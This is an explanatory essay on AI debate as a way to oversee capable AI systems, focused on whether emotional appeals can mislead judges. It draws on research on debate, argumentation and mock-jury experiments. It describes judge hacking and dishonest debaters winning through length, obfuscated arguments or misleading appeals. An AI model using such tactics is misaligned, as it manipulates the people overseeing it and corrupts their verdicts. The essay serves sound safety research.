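# Emotional appeals as a failure mode of AI debate

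## What does debate ask of its judge?

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than the people in charge of them. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, picks the winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train such systems to answer honestly. The hope is that the true answer is usually easier to defend, so a judge who could not have found it alone can still recognise it after hearing two strong debaters argue.

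Whether debate works depends on the judge. An emotional appeal is wording, a story or an image meant to sway the judge by arousing a feeling such as fear, pity, anger or disgust. If such appeals can win debates for the wrong answer, a system trained to win may learn to make them.

### Why people cannot simply rate the answers

Developers train language models partly on ratings. A person, or another model standing in for one, scores the model's outputs, and reinforcement learning trains the model to produce more of what scored well. This includes outputs that the rater scored well by mistake.

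For easy tasks this is good enough. Irving and colleagues ordered tasks by how much a human can contribute. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a photograph. Other tasks are ones a person could never perform but can recognise when done successfully, such as a robot's backflip. For still harder tasks, an answer's flaws are too subtle for the rater to notice without help.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) gives several reasons why people's direct answers go wrong. People judge quickly and have biases. They also lack knowledge, such as the medicine and law needed to decide whether an injury amounts to malpractice. Some problems, such as designing the best transit system for a city, need more computation than a human mind can manage. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) points out that even an expert would find it very difficult to judge the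 full output of an autonomous AI agent directly.

More time and a search engine do not necessarily help either. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) recruited 106 freelancers to assess GPT-4's answers to two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation of Lojban, a constructed language. Participants became more confident in the answers after researching the questions online, even when the answers were wrong. Half also received research guidance from GPT-4, which brought no overall advantage.

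Scalable oversight refers to methods that let a weaker supervisor evaluate the work of a more capable AI system. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem as giving accurate feedback during training when human judges have limited skill and time. Debate is meant to solve this by having a second capable system look for flaws in the first one's answer.

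### How a debate runs

In its simplest form the protocol has five steps.

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won.
5. The verdict becomes the reward. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss, and training pushes each of them to raise its chance of winning.

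Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the question of where the judge should go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but the first debater objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. If the first debater can't answer that, Bali wins.

The possible points and counterpoints about Alaska and Bali form a huge branching tree, and the debate follows a single path through it. The path is still informative because each debater has a strong incentive to pick its strongest line. If there were a better objection to Bali, a strong opponent would have raised it. "AI safety via debate" compares this with Go, where an amateur cannot evaluate a professional's moves but can count the score at the end and conclude that the winner is probably the better player.

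A result from complexity theory gives the idea a precise form. Replace the judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows only moderately with the size of the problem. If a single system offers an answer x to a question q and H merely checks it, the method can settle the problems in the class NP, those whose solutions are easy to verify. Now let an opponent reply with y. The first debater wins only if it can find an x that survives every possible y:

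∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

Each further turn adds another "there exists" or "for all". With perfect play and a number of turns that grows polynomially, debate can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory. For example, suppose the question is how many primes there are below some enormous number. One debater, Alice, states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which together imply a count for the upper half. If the total is false, at least one of the half-counts is also false, and her opponent, Bob, says which. Alice then splits that half, and so on down to a single number. The judge does some addition and subtraction and checks whether that one number is prime.

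In the theory, the judge has to do very little but must do it correctly, and the designer can choose a judge to suit the problem. Human judges, however, bring their own feelings and prior beliefs, and Irving and colleagues treat the complexity results only as analogies.

In training, one model usually argues both sides, which keeps them evenly matched. After training, the model can skip the debate and just give the answer it would have opened with. In some versions, one side gives an answer and the other argues against it, instead of each side defending a different answer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026), a generator solves a mathematics problem and a critic argues against the solution. A weaker model judges each exchange eight times. If six of the eight votes go to the generator, it receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25.

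AI researchers also use "debate" to mean a technique in which several models discuss a question and then take a majority vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) distinguishes this technique from debate before a judge, which is the only kind relevant here.

### The central claim

Irving and colleagues base the usefulness of debate on one claim: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a ..." They add that whether this is true in any particular setting is an empirical question. If it is true, they hope the debaters will reach an equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing strategy, and that both will then tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

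"AI Safety via Debate" claims that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because a liar has to keep a story consistent with many facts, while the opponent needs to find only one place where it breaks. The paper tested debate with handwritten digits that two debaters could see and the judge could not. One debater committed to the true label and the other to a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels until the judge had six. They could choose pixels to mislead the judge but could not lie about what a pixel showed. The judge was a small neural network that named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels. When the debaters chose the pixels, the true label won 88.9% of the time.

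In the remaining 11% of debates, the successful lies clustered on a few confusions, such as passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9, whereas the judge's mistakes with random pixels were fairly scattered. Irving and colleagues suspected the cause was a rule that let debaters reveal only nonzero pixels, which kept an honest debater from pointing to an empty spot where an 8 would have had ink. The liar won where the judge was weak and the honest debater could not expose the lie.

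The judge in the experiment was a digit classifier, which has no feelings, so the result supports the general mechanism but leaves open whether it holds for human judges. Trials with people soon found cases where the claim fails. The UK AI Security Institute cites human studies at OpenAI in which dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language or obfuscated arguments, whose flaws are very hard to find.

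Emotion also comes up in the 2018 paper, in connection with a rule that keeps debates short. A debater needs to expose only one flaw in the opponent's case to win, even if the opponent has made several points. Irving and colleagues imagine Bob making one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point, which Alice shows to be misleading. Alice should win under the rule, but the judge may be tempted to go on believing Bob's emotional point. Irving and colleagues thought the judge might need explicit instructions.

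In the original proposal, debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so nobody has to lie. Experimenters usually assign the answers instead, so that they can measure how often the correct answer wins. The honest side is then the debater with the correct answer and the dishonest side is the debater with the incorrect one, whatever either believes. If no dishonest side can beat an honest one in these experiments, a debater who is free to choose an answer has no reason to lie.

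### Debate as an amplifier

Irving and Askell consider what happens when the judge is poor. They describe debate as an amplifier. If a judge has a bias but will correct for it once told, an honest debater can point it out, and the verdict will be better than the judge's unaided opinion. A judge who can check facts but doesn't know which ones matter benefits similarly.

With a weaker judge, the same process makes the arguments worse. A judge who accepts any statement that flatters a prejudice will hear more such statements, because they win. A judge with strong confirmation bias may accept misleading evidence and then reject the argument that shows why it misleads. With a judge like this, Irving and Askell write, the best possible debater "might be quite malicious". A more capable debater makes the problem worse because it is better at finding the judge's weakness.

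If this picture is right, there may be a threshold of judging ability above which debate works and below which it fails. Irving and Askell call this threshold model "only intuition" and list ways it could be wrong. The range of ability between failure and success could be very wide. The threshold could also vary so much from question to question that even strong judges fall short on many of them. Irving and Askell did not know whether people are above or below the threshold.

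On this account, a judge's strength against emotional appeals depends on what the judge does after the opponent has answered the appeal. A strong judge may feel the pull of a frightening story but discounts it accordingly on hearing that it is unrepresentative, while a weak judge hears the same reply and stays frightened. The same person could easily be a strong judge on one subject and a weak judge on another.

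Emotion may not always make people worse judges. Irving and Askell suggest that people may judge calm, factual debates better than emotional ones, but allow that the reverse could be true. The earlier paper noted a 2011 experiment by Goel and Vartanian in which strong negative emotions reduced belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion.

### Errors that a debater can learn

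If a tired judge sometimes picks the wrong winner at random, the mistakes favour neither side and average out over thousands of training debates. Buhl and colleagues therefore worry only about systematic judge error, meaning mistakes judges make predictably, so a debater can learn to cause them. Their example is claims that play on human biases or emotions.

A judge's accuracy on everyday questions is a poor guide to their accuracy once the debaters have been trained. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) distinguishes the questions people normally face from the questions trained debaters put to them. A judge might be wrong on only one ordinary question in a hundred, but debaters whose reward depends on the verdict can steer the exchange toward questions like that one, and the judge may then be wrong most of the time.

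Judge hacking means winning a judge's approval through the judge's systematic errors rather than through correct answers. It can happen without any intent to deceive if training rewards whatever wins approval. In early runs by Kenton and colleagues, critics with no word limit wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, because the AI judge favoured length. The researchers think judge hacking is probably the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the players. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) raises the concern that systematic flaws in human judgment may likewise give an advantage to strategies that exploit them.

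How much of this applies to emotion depends partly on the questions being debated. Buhl and colleagues wrote their safety argument for an AI system that does technical AI research, and left out questions that involve value judgements. They expect moral and emotional bias to be less common in that setting, but still consider good human input one of the hardest parts of the argument to secure. A debate about medical treatment or criminal punishment would give debaters far more opportunity to appeal to emotion.

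### Three conditions for failure

An emotional appeal can carry real information, and a judge who responds to it may be responding correctly. The danger comes from a misleading emotional appeal, one that moves the verdict further than the information it carries warrants. For such appeals to make debate fail as a training method, three conditions have to hold together:

1. The appeal sways judges.
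2. The opponent cannot cancel it, whether by exposing it or by making an equally strong appeal.
3. Training leads debaters to use it.

Evidence for one condition is weak evidence for the others. For example, a story may persuade people who hear only that story but stop persuading them once somebody replies. Another appeal may remain persuasive after every reply and still never appear in training, because some other tactic wins more often.

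A small model shows how the conditions interact. The numbers are illustrative and come from no experiment. Let p be the probability that the honest side wins. Its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), are zero when the two sides are equally likely to win and rise as the honest side's chances improve. Suppose that they equal the honest side's advantage in evidence, E, plus the difference between the emotional pull of the honest side's case, A_h, and that of the dishonest side's case, A_d:

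ln(p / (1 − p)) = E + (A_h − A_d)

| Situation | E | A_h | A_d | Log-odds | Honest side wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No emotional appeals | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 73% |
| Equal appeals on both sides | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 73% |
| Only the dishonest side appeals | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 38% |
| The same appeal after a partly successful rebuttal | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 62% |
| The same appeal against much stronger evidence | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 82% |

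Equal appeals, however strong, leave the honest side's chance of winning at 73%, because only the difference between them matters. If only the dishonest side has an appeal, worth 1.5, that chance drops to 38%. A rebuttal that removes two thirds of the appeal's force raises it above 50% again, but not back to 73%. An appeal that decides a close case does much less damage when the evidence is lopsided. With an evidence advantage of 3, the honest side's chance would be 95% without any appeal.

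The third condition follows from the rewards. The appeal raises the dishonest side's chance of winning from 27% to 62%, so training will reinforce it. But the honest side has the same incentive, since an appeal worth 1.5 from it alone would raise its chance from 73% to 92%. Training could therefore lead both sides to make emotional appeals and leave the verdicts as accurate as before. The effect on accuracy depends mostly on whether false answers offer better emotional material than true ones, or whether the honest side is less able to use the material it has.

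The model adds feeling to evidence, which is probably too simple for real judges. A frightened judge may also read the evidence differently, which would change E itself.

### What experiments compare

To find out whether an opponent helps the judge, researchers compare debate with a version of the task that has no opponent. They usually choose consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer. In many experiments the judge may question the adviser. Experimenters commonly assign the adviser the wrong answer to defend half the time, so a judge who always defers will be right only half the time. For emotional appeals, this comparison helps test the second condition. If an appeal misleads judges in consultancy but not in debate, the opponent has cancelled its effect.

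Experiments also need debaters with some advantage over the judge. In 2018 AI systems were weaker than people at most tasks of interest, so Irving and colleagues proposed using debaters who know more than the judge as a substitute for debaters who think better. Many later studies use this information asymmetry, usually by letting the debaters read a source text that the judge cannot see.

A text hidden from the judge is an imperfect substitute for debaters who are more capable than the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used no hidden text and relied instead on a capability gap, with a strong model debating and human non-experts or weaker models judging. Debate made the human judges more accurate and had mixed effects on the AI judges. The researchers suggest that debate may help most when it supplies information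 the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to give up an existing belief. Experiments with a hidden text mostly test the first situation, whereas a judge who feels a strong emotion may be closer to the second.

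## When is an emotional appeal a fair argument?

In the *Rhetoric*, from the fourth century BC, Aristotle wrote that a speech can persuade by proving its point or seeming to, by making the speaker seem trustworthy, or by putting listeners into an emotional state that changes how they judge. He wrote that jurors who feel friendly towards a defendant think the defendant did little or no wrong, while angry jurors think the opposite.

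The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric* explains that Aristotle took emotions to depend closely on what people believe. Anger goes with the belief that someone has unjustifiably slighted you or people close to you. A speaker who wants to make jurors angry therefore has to convince them that such a slight took place. If Aristotle was right, an opponent can dispute that claim. Once the judge learns that the slight never happened, the anger has lost its basis, although the judge may stay angry.

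Aristotle seems to have had mixed feelings about emotional appeals. In the first chapter of the Rhetoric he warns against arousing anger, fear or pity in a juror, which he compares to bending a ruler before using it. In the next chapter he accepts emotion as a proper means of persuasion. Some early twentieth-century scholars attributed the conflict to a second author or a clumsy editor. Christof Rapp more recently read Aristotle as attacking earlier teachers of rhetoric, who dealt mostly with emotion and taught ready-made formulas for arousing it that had nothing to do with the case. Athenian law had a term for this, "speaking outside the subject". On Rapp's reading, a prosecutor may make the jury angry about what the defendant did, but may not use a tearful speech that would suit any trial.

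Aristotle also thought it was easier to persuade people of what is just and good than of the opposite, and AI debate is based on a similar hope.

### Fallacy or evidence?

Logic textbooks traditionally list appeals to emotion among the fallacies, meaning arguments that seem better than they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* illustrates the appeal to pity with the argument that you should believe a man did not embezzle some paintings because his family suffered so much during the Depression. Even if the family did suffer, that has no bearing on whether he took the paintings. Oklahoma State University's textbook chapter *Informal Fallacies* similarly advises readers not to accept a conclusion from someone who uses scare tactics.

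A more careful version of this view allows some emotional appeals. Teaching notes from Lander University call an appeal to pity fallacious if it is irrelevant to the conclusion or out of proportion to the context, which implies that a relevant and proportionate appeal may be acceptable. Gilbert (2004) says the older attitude among logicians treats emotion as an unfortunate disruption in an otherwise logical world, and argues for softening that attitude.

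In *The Place of Emotion in Argument*, the philosopher Douglas Walton (1992) works through fifty-six case studies and sorts emotional appeals into reasonable ones, weak ones that invite critical questions, and fallacious ones. He holds that anyone who alleges a fallacy has to support the charge from the text and its context. He defines a fallacy as a technique of argument misused in a way that hinders the purpose of the conversation. The same appeal could therefore be fair in one sort of conversation and fallacious in another.

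In a 1995 review of *The Place of Emotion in Argument*, Deigh agrees that emotional appeals can be sound but rejects this definition. He imagines a negotiator who wins over a stubborn counterpart with a circular argument. The resulting deal achieves the purpose of the conversation, but the argument is still circular. A similar problem arises in AI debate, where the honest side could win with a misleading appeal. The verdict would be correct, but the appeal that persuaded the judge might work just as well for a false answer.

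Deigh compares emotions to the senses. People draw inferences from both, and both sometimes mislead. He points out that statistics mislead people too, but nobody concludes that all statistical arguments are fallacious. He separates two faults with the example of a lawyer who wants to keep a client out of prison. If the lawyer exaggerates the client's illness, the sympathy is inflated, though the illness is still relevant because prison is harder on the sick. If the lawyer dwells on the hard lives of the client's ancestors, the sympathy is misplaced, because those lives have no bearing on the sentence.

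Anthropic adopts a similar standard in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. The document permits appeals to emotion that are "accurate and relevant", which excludes appeals that are exaggerated or beside the point. This standard is one of the document's honesty rules, which cover only what the model sincerely asserts. A persuasive essay that a user requests therefore does not break them, and an argument for an assigned side in a debate would presumably be exempt too.

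### Where the feeling comes from

Psychologists draw a related distinction based on an emotion's cause, and *Emotion and Decision Making* (Lerner, Li and colleagues, 2014) reviews the research. Integral emotion, such as anxiety about a risky investment, arises from the decision itself. Incidental emotion comes from something else and carries over into the decision, usually without the person noticing.

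In a 1983 experiment by Johnson and Tversky, participants read newspaper stories that put them in a good or bad mood and then estimated how many people die from various causes, such as heart disease. Those who read upsetting stories gave higher estimates, and it made little difference whether the cause of death resembled anything in the story. A debater could therefore sway a judge's estimate of a risk with a distressing anecdote that is unrelated to the question.

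The emotion the debater arouses also matters. In studies that Lerner and colleagues describe, fearful people were pessimistic about risks and angry people were optimistic. Anger also made people more likely to hold individuals responsible for events, while sadness made them more likely to blame circumstances. In a debate over whether a surgeon or a hospital's procedures caused a death, the side blaming the surgeon would gain from an angry judge, and the side blaming the procedures would gain from a sad one.

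Incidental emotion should not affect a verdict, since its cause lies outside the case. It may also be easier to counteract. In one study, incidental anxiety had less effect on the risk estimates of people who were good at understanding emotions once they knew its source. An opponent in a debate could likewise try telling the judge where the emotion came from.

Integral emotion is often a useful guide, but not always a reliable one. Someone afraid of flying may drive instead, even though driving the same distance is more likely to kill them. According to Lerner and colleagues, an integral emotion is hard to detach from its object once attached. A judge frightened by the subject of the debate may therefore be harder to reassure than one frightened by an irrelevant story.

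Removing emotion altogether could make matters worse. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex helps combine emotion with thought. People with injuries to this part of the brain repeatedly choose the riskier of two financial options, even to the point of bankruptcy, although they understand that it is the worse choice. Their skin responses suggest that they lack the bodily signals that make other people wary. This is good evidence that emotion helps people choose well for themselves, but less direct evidence that it helps judges decide which of two arguments is better.

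### One story, two questions

Suppose two AI systems are debating a heart drug, and one tells the judge about a 51-year-old man who died nine days after his first dose and whose daughters found him on the kitchen floor. Whether the story is a fair argument depends on the question being debated.

If the question is whether the drug caused the deaths of patients who took it, the timing counts for something, but perhaps not much. Imagine that 100,000 people start the drug and that 1% of people like them die each year anyway. About 25 of them will die within nine days of the first dose even if the drug is harmless:

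100,000 × 0.01 × 9/365 ≈ 25

A debater could easily find a sad story among 25 deaths. The daughters' grief adds no evidence, because it would be just as great if ordinary heart disease had killed their father. Evidence D supports a hypothesis H to the extent that the likelihood ratio, P(D | H) / P(D | not H), is greater than 1. The ratio for the grief is 1, so it leaves the odds unchanged and should not affect the verdict.

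Now suppose the question is whether the drug's risk is acceptable. The judge has to weigh the deaths against the benefits, and the story helps the judge understand what one of those deaths means to a family. A judge who felt nothing might count the deaths correctly but still have a poor idea of how much they matter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, appeals to pity fit most naturally in reasoning about what to do, and are more likely to be fallacious when people use them to decide what to believe.

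Even here the story can mislead, because it describes a family that lost someone and leaves out the families whose fathers the drug kept alive. The opponent could tell the judge about one of those families. If neither side can tell a representative story, the judge still needs the numbers.

Real questions often involve both facts and values. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* observes that the two are hard to separate, and that people who say whether an outcome is better or worse are usually answering about both. In a debate on whether to withdraw the drug, the judge needs some feeling for the deaths to decide how much they matter, but the same feeling may lead the judge to overestimate the drug's role in causing them.

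Evaluative questions have no answer key. Irving and Askell suggest using the answer a person would give if they had all the relevant knowledge, unlimited time to think and help avoiding their own biases. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. By that standard, an emotional appeal misleads a judge if the judge would give it less weight after such reflection. Irving and Askell are unsure whether the idea is well defined for real people, and nobody can carry out the procedure in full. Experiments on debate therefore mostly use questions with known answers, where feelings are least useful for finding the answer.

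### A working test

One way to detect a misleading emotional appeal is to rewrite the argument so that it arouses less emotion, without changing its claims, and see whether the verdict changes. A judge who has read one version will remember it when judging the other, so the test needs either two comparable groups of judges, each reading one version, or an AI judge that has no memory of the other version.

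The result can be a number. With the win rates from the illustrative model above, 62% for the dishonest side with its appeal and 27% without, the difference in log-odds gives back the appeal's strength:

ln(0.62 / 0.38) − ln(0.27 / 0.73) ≈ 1.5

It is hard to change the emotion in an argument while keeping every claim. In *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, Chen and Eger (2025) had the language model GPT-4o add or remove emotion in arguments from parliamentary debates and other sources. Crowdworkers then compared a sample of the rewrites with the originals. On average, they rated the similarity 4.5 out of 5, where 4 means the same claims with minor differences in content and 5 means identical content. That is similar enough for many purposes, though a small change in content could still decide a close debate. The rules of a debate could also require a similar rewriter to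 remove emotion from the debaters' arguments before the judge sees them.

The test fails when the feeling is itself relevant information. Deigh argues that a flat description of truly wretched circumstances gives a false idea of them. In a debate about whether conditions in a prison are cruel, a rewriter might change "prisoners scream through the night" to "prisoners are audible at night". The verdict may well change, and the new one may be worse because "scream" was part of the evidence. If the correct answer is known, an experimenter can check which wording leads more judges to it. Otherwise, a changed verdict shows that the wording mattered but not which version was misleading.

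Rewriting an argument in flat language can also miss a misleading appeal. A flat version of the embezzlement argument still contains the claim that the man's family suffered during the Depression, which may still evoke pity. If it does, the verdict stays the same even though the pity is misplaced. To catch this, the experimenter has to delete the irrelevant claim and see whether the verdict changes. Courts do something similar when they exclude evidence as unfairly prejudicial. Rewriting is still the better test for inflated emotion.

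### Other ways to win over a judge

Debaters can sway a judge without arousing much feeling. The same death could appear in an argument in several ways:

| Form | How a debater might use it |
|---|---|
| Plain statement | "A man of 51 died of heart failure nine days after his first dose." |
| Emotional appeal | "His daughters found him on the kitchen floor, and they still ask why nobody stopped this." |
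| Vividness | "He took the first yellow tablet on a Tuesday, with half a glass of orange juice." |
| Jargon | "The decedent exhibited acute decompensated heart failure on day nine post-initiation." |
| Apparent expertise | "Anyone who has treated these patients will recognise the pattern." |
| Length | The debater spreads the plain statement over two pages. |
| Tangled argument | Twelve steps lead from the dose to the death, and one of them contains a subtle error. |

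Apparent expertise falls under what Aristotle called the speaker's character. He thought character mattered most when there are no exact criteria and opinions are unsettled. A judge also most needs help from a debate in those cases.

These tactics need different defences. A word limit restrains length and a glossary helps with jargon, but neither would stop a one-sentence emotional appeal about the daughters. Evidence about one tactic also transfers poorly to another. In the experiments where AI critics won by writing at length, or where human debaters hid a flaw in an obfuscated argument, fear and pity had little to do with the judge's failure.

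Emotion is hard to study alone because a writer who adds feeling to an argument often adds length and concrete detail as well. Lerner and colleagues note that vivid emotions are especially able to override good reasons. Chen and Eger criticise earlier computational studies of emotion and convincingness for not controlling for such factors. In their own study, readers compared each version of an argument with a separate argument for the same position, to reduce the influence of opinions about whether emotion ought to count. The readers also reported which text aroused the stronger emotion. Without such a check, an experimenter cannot tell whether an argument written to be emotional had that effect on readers.

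## Do emotional appeals change jury verdicts?

Trials are the closest human parallel to AI debate. Two lawyers argue for opposite conclusions, whatever they privately believe, and jurors who did not see the events choose between them. Lawyers have long suspected that feelings decide many trials. In *Heart Versus Head*, Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie (2015) quote the American trial lawyer Clarence Darrow, who thought that a lawyer's main job was to make the jury like the client and that the facts of the crime mattered relatively little. They suspect that Darrow exaggerated but was partly right.

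Jury trials are an imperfect parallel to AI debate. In a criminal trial the prosecution has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, whereas the judge of a debate picks whichever side seems more likely to be right. Jurors also see and hear witnesses, while AI debaters usually exchange text. Much of the emotion in a trial comes from the evidence, such as a photograph of a wound, rather than from the lawyers' choice of words.

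In a mock-jury experiment, participants read or watch a randomly assigned version of a trial, and each gives a verdict. Ideally, every version contains the same evidence about who is responsible, and only the emotional material differs. Any difference in verdicts too large to be chance then comes from that material. Most of these experiments record individual votes, without the deliberation of a real jury.

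### Gruesome evidence

Many of the experiments use gruesome evidence, because courts often have to decide whether jurors may see it. In *The Influence of Gruesome Verbal Evidence on Mock Juror Verdicts*, Bright and Goodman-Delahunty (2004) had 68 psychology students read the transcript of an invented trial in which a man was accused of murdering his estranged wife. In one version the killer stabbed her in the chest, while in the other the killer tortured her for more than half an hour, cut her face beyond recognition and tried to cut off her head. The other evidence against the husband was the same in both. Of the students who read the gruesome version, 34.4% convicted him, compared with 13.9% of those who read the plain one.

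That is a shift of about 1.2 in log-odds, the scale of the illustrative model above. The estimate is very rough, because the percentages correspond to 11 students out of 32 and 5 out of 36. A 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from almost zero to about 40 percentage points. The two versions also describe different crimes. A juror might reasonably think that someone who destroys a woman's face hated her, which points to an estranged husband more than to a burglar. If some jurors reasoned this way, some of the extra convictions were a response to information about who committed the crime.

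In Bright and Goodman-Delahunty's *Gruesome Evidence and Emotion* (2006), 102 mock jurors read about a murder with or without detailed descriptions of the victim's wounds, and saw gruesome photographs, neutral photographs or none. The descriptions affected neither their emotions nor their verdicts, but the photographs made a large difference. A press release from the researchers' university, *Grisly court evidence makes juries more likely to convict* (2007), gives conviction rates of 41.2% with gruesome photographs, 38.2% with neutral ones and 8.8% with none.

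If the three groups were equal in size, 14 of 34 jurors convicted after seeing gruesome photographs and 13 of 34 after seeing neutral ones. Most of the effect seems to come from showing photographs at all. Perhaps any picture makes a crime more vivid, or makes the prosecution's case look better documented. The neutral photographs may also have aroused some feeling. *The influence of gruesome evidence on juror emotion and decision making* (Bright, 2008) reports that any photographs had similar effects on mock jurors' emotions, although gruesome ones changed their assessment of the evidence more.

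A 2018 meta-analysis by Grady and colleagues examined the effect of gruesome photographs on verdicts. According to *Gore, gut feelings, and guilt* (van Doorn, Hoek and van Wingerden, 2025), it found a small increase in guilty verdicts compared with neutral photographs and a larger one compared with no photographs. The press release's claim that gruesome evidence can make jurors up to five times more likely to convict depends on comparing gruesome photographs with none.

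Some experiments found no effect on verdicts. Nemeth (2002), in *The impact of gruesome evidence on mock juror decision making*, tried to replicate a 1997 experiment in which gruesome photographs had nearly doubled convictions. In Nemeth's simulated capital trial, neither gruesome photographs nor gruesome testimony changed the verdicts. However, participants did not perceive the gruesome versions as more gruesome, so the experiment may not have tested whether gruesomeness affects verdicts. In a second experiment, highly gruesome photographs again left verdicts unchanged but made participants more likely to choose a death sentence. These participants may have used the photographs appropriately, since how terrible a crime was is more relevant to the sentence than to who committed it.

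### Colour photographs and a severed leg

A photograph shows nearly the same facts in colour as in black and white, so comparing the two helps separate the effect of emotion from the effect of information. Salerno made this comparison in two murder-trial experiments in 2017, with 193 and 354 online participants. According to van Doorn and colleagues, gruesome photographs aroused more disgust and led to more guilty verdicts in colour than in black and white. Jacobs concluded in *For Gruesome Crimes, Color Photos May Lead to Guilty Verdicts* that courts could give jurors the visual information in black and white.

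That advice may not work for every case. Salerno and Phalen (2020), in *The Impact Of Gruesome Photographs On Mock Jurors’ Emotional Responses*, tested a civil lawsuit based on a real one with 211 online participants and found that colour made no significant difference to emotions or verdicts. A driver lost his leg when a guardrail speared his car, and he sued the manufacturer. Both sides agreed on how he lost the leg, and every participant read the medical details. The two sides disputed whether the company had knowingly made part of the guardrail too small in order to save money.

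A photograph of the severed leg has no bearing on that dispute. But participants who saw it felt more disgust, and those who felt more disgust were more likely to find the company liable. The photograph did not change how much money they awarded, although the severity of an injury is relevant to damages.

Salerno and Phalen review earlier civil experiments, which had mixed results. Photographs of a girl with a bleeding head wound increased findings of liability. Photographs of an injured hand did not change ratings of the defendant's negligence but made more participants willing to award damages. These experiments used undergraduates, and two of the three were decades old and had small samples.

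### What this means for written debates

In the 2006 experiment, detailed written descriptions of wounds changed neither the jurors' verdicts nor their emotions. This is some evidence that such writing arouses little feeling, but the experiment doesn't show whether writing that does arouse feeling can change verdicts. The result therefore offers only limited reassurance about AI debates, which usually take place in text.

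The torture story in the 2004 experiment was also text, and participants who read it convicted more often. It differed from the plain version in what happened to the victim, whereas the 2006 descriptions only added detail about her wounds. A debater may persuade more by choosing an upsetting fact than by describing an ordinary one in upsetting language. Bright concludes, in a thesis covering five studies, that gruesome verbal evidence may push jurors towards conviction, especially when the rest of the case against the defendant is weak.

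Text is generally less moving than film. In *Victims, Vignettes, and Videos*, Dawtry, Callan and colleagues (2020) cite research in which people reported stronger emotions after watching a video than after reading the same information. They also show that strong emotion can backfire. People sometimes protect their belief that the world is fair by thinking less of an innocent victim, and across 55 experiments this reaction was larger when the suffering was more vivid and real. A debater who tries too hard to arouse pity could therefore make the judge like the victim less.

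### How a feeling changes a verdict

Disgust or anger could lead to a conviction in at least two ways. The feeling may make jurors want to see somebody punished, as ASU News' *ASU professor looks at impact of color photos in court trials* (2017) explains. It may also change how they read the rest of the evidence. Jurors who already want to blame the defendant may remember the damaging testimony better and look harder for holes in the defence. In the illustrative model, the wish to punish would add to the prosecution's emotional pull, while the biased reading would change the strength of the evidence.

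Salerno and Phalen found signs of the biased reading. They asked participants how far they agreed with ten statements about evidence unrelated to the injury, five favouring each side. The photograph raised disgust by 0.48 points on a five-point scale. Each extra point of disgust went with 0.35 points more agreement with the injured man's evidence, and each extra point of agreement went with an increase of 2.24 in the log-odds of a verdict against the company. Multiplying the three numbers gives the photograph's effect by this route:

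0.48 × 0.35 × 2.24 ≈ 0.38

Disgusted participants also agreed less with the company's evidence, and the same calculation for that route gives about 0.25. Together, the two routes would raise an even chance of winning to about 65%. An opponent who pointed out that the photograph was irrelevant might not undo this, because the judge might agree and set the photograph aside but still believe the company's witnesses less than before.

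The calculation assumes that disgust caused the change in how participants saw the evidence. Salerno and Phalen assigned the photograph at random but could not do the same with disgust, so some participants may have reported more disgust because they already blamed the company.

Phalen, Bettis and colleagues (2025), in *Jurymen Seldom Rule Against a Person That They Like*, found a similar pattern in a much larger sample. Their 2,041 participants read one of three civil cases, about a missed diagnosis, an insurance claim and a failed genetic test. Those who felt more resentment, outrage and disgust towards the defendant agreed more with the plaintiff's evidence, even on matters unrelated to the defendant's behaviour, such as whether the mother in the genetic test case would have ended her pregnancy had she known the result. But participants reported their emotions after giving their verdicts,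 and the researchers acknowledge that participants' judgments may have contributed to their emotions.

Experiments that change people's emotions directly could show whether emotion affects verdicts, but their results so far conflict. Nemeth made some of his participants angry or sad before they judged the case, and neither emotion affected their verdicts. In other research that Salerno and Phalen cite, people who were angry about something unrelated judged the same act to be more intentional. In an experiment that Phalen and colleagues describe, participants who learned that a drunk driver had killed the defendant's brother were more likely to find her innocent, and they interpreted the facts in a way that fitted their sympathy.

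It is also unclear which emotions matter most. Van Doorn and colleagues reviewed nine experiments that tested whether an emotion explained the effect of gruesome evidence on verdicts. Disgust explained the effect in three of the six experiments that measured it. Anger mostly did not, although Bright and Goodman-Delahunty found in 2006 that anger at the defendant made the prosecution's evidence seem stronger. Anger about the crime in general had no such effect. Most of the nine experiments had fewer than 50 participants in each group, too few to detect a modest effect reliably.

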